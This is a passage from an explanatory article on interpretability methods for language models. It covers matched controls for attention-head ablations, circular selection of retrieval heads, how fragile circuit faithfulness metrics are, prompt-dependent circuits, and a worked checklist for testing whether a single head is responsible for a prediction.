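The selected heads also need to be compared with matched controls, which are other sets of heads that share a property that could explain the result by itself, such as the number of heads or their layers. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five.

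| Heads | Average effect on held-out prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 nats | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Heads from the same layers | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

None of the control sets matched the selected heads, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Matching the layers mattered because four of the five heads are in the first two layers. Damage there can disrupt everything downstream, as it did when Xu removed random heads from OLMo's first layer.

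These controls rule out luck, but they provide little evidence about what the heads do. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974. When a ranking is that stable, the top five heads from one half will beat random heads on the other half, whatever their function.

Huang therefore tested whether the heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic, by subtracting their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads, and the p-value was 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. The five heads clearly affect copying in GPT-2 small, but there is no good evidence that they are specialised for it. The evidence was much stronger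 in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 nats and the p-value was 0.001.

The arithmetic comparison may be somewhat biased against the heads. Lowering the correct token's logit by 1 reduces its log-probability by about 0.67 nats if its probability is 44%, but by almost 1 nat if its probability is 0.06%, which is roughly what the model typically gives the correct sum. A head that supported both answers equally would therefore look more important for arithmetic. A task the model can do would be a better comparison.

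Huang used only zero ablation. The 0.412 nats is also an average of five separate removals, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together.

### When the selection rule guarantees the result

Choosing heads by one measure and testing them by a closely related one can make the test circular. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) had to address this problem in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. Retrieval heads find information in a long prompt. The standard detection method credits a head when the token it attends to most is inside the relevant passage and matches the token the model outputs.

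The standard method works for copying, but not when the model has to infer the answer. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki", the name of a person the passage connects with it. Under the standard method, the best head scored 0.97 on literal copying but only 0.03 on NoLiMa, a benchmark that requires this kind of inference and hides one relevant sentence in up to 5,000 tokens of other text.

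The new method, LOCOS, splits a head's direct logit attribution by the token it reads from:

contribution of token j = (attention to j) × (what the head writes from j)·w(answer)

score = Σ over the relevant sentence − (length of the sentence / length of the rest) × Σ over the rest

The scaling compares the relevant sentence with an average stretch of other text of the same length. In the paper's illustrative example, a 12-token sentence adds 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens together add 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, the 58.3 becomes 0.23, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5.

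Gema and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They ablated the top heads and measured ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on 800 held-out prompts. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before ablation:

| How the heads were chosen | Score without the top 5 | Score without the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
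| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Standard method, using literal copying | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Standard method, using NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In five of the six models, removing the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero.

But LOCOS picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so removing them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. To test this, Gema and colleagues also removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores. They argue that these heads also write strongly to the answer token, but mainly from irrelevant parts of the prompt. Removing them did no more damage than removing random heads. This suggests that writing to the answer token isn't enough to explain the collapse, and that the source of what a head writes matters.

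The control has two weaknesses. A head also gets a negative score if it reads the relevant sentence and lowers the answer's logit, and removing such a head should help the model. The form of ablation may also have spared the control heads. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with an average one, so the head's attention no longer depended on the prompt's content and spread out roughly evenly, but they didn't change what the head writes from each token. A head that relied on one sentence can no longer attend mainly to it, but a head that gathers small contributions from the whole prompt could keep much of its effect. A stronger test would be to match the two groups on how much they add to the answer's logit, then zero the output of both.

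Other checks support the claim that these are retrieval heads. Removing them left recall of memorised facts and simple arithmetic near their original levels, but reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several passages. LOCOS's advantage over other methods was less consistent. Across two further benchmarks and six models, removing LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of 12 cases. In Gemma-3-27B, removing 20 heads chosen by a version of the score that used attention alone cut ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

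The results also apply to the LOCOS heads as a group more than to individual heads. When Gema and colleagues patched one head at a time, the ten heads with the largest effects included only two of the top ten LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They recommend treating the LOCOS heads as a circuit that matters collectively.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed how much a circuit's score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of ablation choices.

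They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had kept 87% of the logit difference in Wang and colleagues' original test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablating connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well above 100% when the test respected token positions |
| Using another prompt's output as the replacement instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating whole heads |
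| Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Averaging over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Using prompts that name the subject first instead of second | Higher |
| Averaging each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Higher |

The last change can have a large effect. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%.

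Miller and colleagues also found that the score varied widely between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They worried that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extreme scores mostly came from prompts on which the model's own behaviour was close to zero, so the formula divided by a tiny number. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The concern still applies to prompts with ordinary-sized effects, where a bad percentage means a real mismatch.

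The choice of ablation can determine which parts belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer compiled from known code, so they knew the correct mechanism. One connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same on every prompt. Swapping in its signal from another prompt changed nothing, so by that test the connection was unnecessary. But replacing the signal with zeros destroyed the position information and broke the model. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this model and one other, but they recovered both circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the reference circuits with the same kind of ablation as the search. Researchers who claim that a head matters therefore need to state what their ablation removed.

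### Different prompts, different circuits

The importance of a component can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An importance score averaged over both groups would describe a mixture of circuits that the model may never use on any single prompt.

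Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found a similar split on the indirect-object task. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters according to which name came first, while Pythia-160M's depended more on surface wording. The split by name order may help explain why the circuit scored differently on the two orders in Miller and colleagues' tests.

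Name mover 9.9 appeared in both of GPT-2 small's clusters, but very different signals directed its attention in each. When the indirect object came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automated system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions come from a language model, so they are only suggestive. Still, a researcher who tested only one order could correctly conclude that head 9.9 copies the name but wrongly assume that it finds the name the same way in both orders.

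Other studies suggest some of this variation is less important than it looks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits in models that rate text, then reworded the instruction and traced them again. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits from before and after the rewording overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than using different examples did. Without that baseline, a researcher might have attributed the difference between the circuits to the wording.

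*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an even clearer case. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using words of different frequencies. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency overlapped by only 38.5%. Circuits for different frequencies overlapped by 36.6%, nearly as much, so their low overlap is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

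The researchers then tested whether the differences between the circuits had any function. They took the connections found for only one frequency band and added them to a core common to all the circuits. This improved performance on the other bands nearly as much as on the band itself (81% to 97% of the improvement). The same tests did find a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules, so the method can detect real specialisation.

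Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only word frequency, so their result doesn't show that Wu and colleagues' template groups are equally interchangeable. Wu and colleagues report a case where transfer failed badly. When they patched in a circuit from one prompt to make a plural verb more likely on another, the model shifted towards the singular. Testing a component on prompts it was not selected on therefore tells us more than comparing lists of components.

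Researchers can also vary the wording of examples when searching for key components. *Beyond Patching* scores heads using slopes averaged over five paraphrases of each example. Its ten highest-ranked heads on the indirect-object task all belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, but a standard method without paraphrases did equally well. Averaging reduces dependence on one phrasing but may blend mechanisms that different phrasings trigger.

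### A test for one responsible head

Suppose a researcher believes that one head is responsible for a prediction. The following steps would expose the main ways this could be wrong:

1. Confirm that the intervention changes only that head's output before the output projection. This catches code that removes a mixture of heads.
2. Plot rank beside the logit difference and the log-probability. If rank jumps and the other two rise by an ordinary amount, the head moved the token over a threshold without doing most of the work.
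3. Measure the margin and list the competing tokens. A tight cluster of competitors can exaggerate a small contribution, a wide margin can hide a large one, and a logit difference may use a wrong answer that was never the main rival.
4. Change the order in which heads are added, the replacement value and the direction of patching. This exposes credit that depends on an arbitrary order, damage from an unnatural replacement, and components that patching in one direction misses.
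5. Remove the head together with others, and then remove the others without it. This exposes shared work and compensation.
6. Repeat the measurement on new prompts with different wording, next to matched heads, and on another task the model can do. This exposes lucky selection, dependence on one template and general damage to the model.

In the four-head example, partial decoding seemed to show that head C was responsible. The table applies the main measurements to C and to head A, assuming again that the fifty competitors are evenly spaced between 4.1 and 4.9 and that no other token has a noticeable probability:

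| Measurement | Head C | Head A |
|---|---|---|
| Rank before and after adding the head in order | 50, then 0 | 50, then 50 |
| Rise in the logit difference | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Rise in log-probability | 0.98 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Rank after removing only this head | 0 | 50 |
| Rank after restoring only this head | 50 | 50 |

The intervention on head C is sound if removing C lowers the correct token's logit from 6 to 5 and leaves the other heads unchanged. The second step already undermines the claim that C is a key component. C raises the log-probability by 0.98 nats, about as much as B (0.99) and D (0.95), so it differs from them only in the jump in rank.

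The competing tokens explain the jump in rank, since C happens to act when the correct token is just below the cluster. Changing the order of the heads or moving the competing tokens can make the jump occur at another head. Removing B and D while keeping C returns the token to rank 50, as does removing B and C. B and D are natural matched controls for C and have the same effect on the logit, so the claim that C is a key component fails.

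Removing head A does the most damage here, by both rank and the continuous measures. On prompts with a wider margin, head A's rank score could fall to zero while its contribution to the logit stayed the same.

Replacing A's output with its mean across prompts could show whether A's contribution depends on context. If A adds 3 to this token's logit on every prompt, mean ablation leaves that contribution in place and the logit stays at 6. A would then be promoting the token regardless of context, much like the head that always favoured "bottom". If A adds 3 only when the token is correct, mean ablation would remove most of the contribution.

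Restoring A alone leaves the token at rank 50, and removing B, C and D together lowers the logit by 3, the same loss as removing A. If A's effect also holds up on new prompts and against matched heads, the researcher can say that A is the largest single contributor and is necessary for the token to rank first on this prompt. But A is not solely responsible, because the other three heads supply the other half of the logit, and at least two of them are also necessary for the token to rank first.
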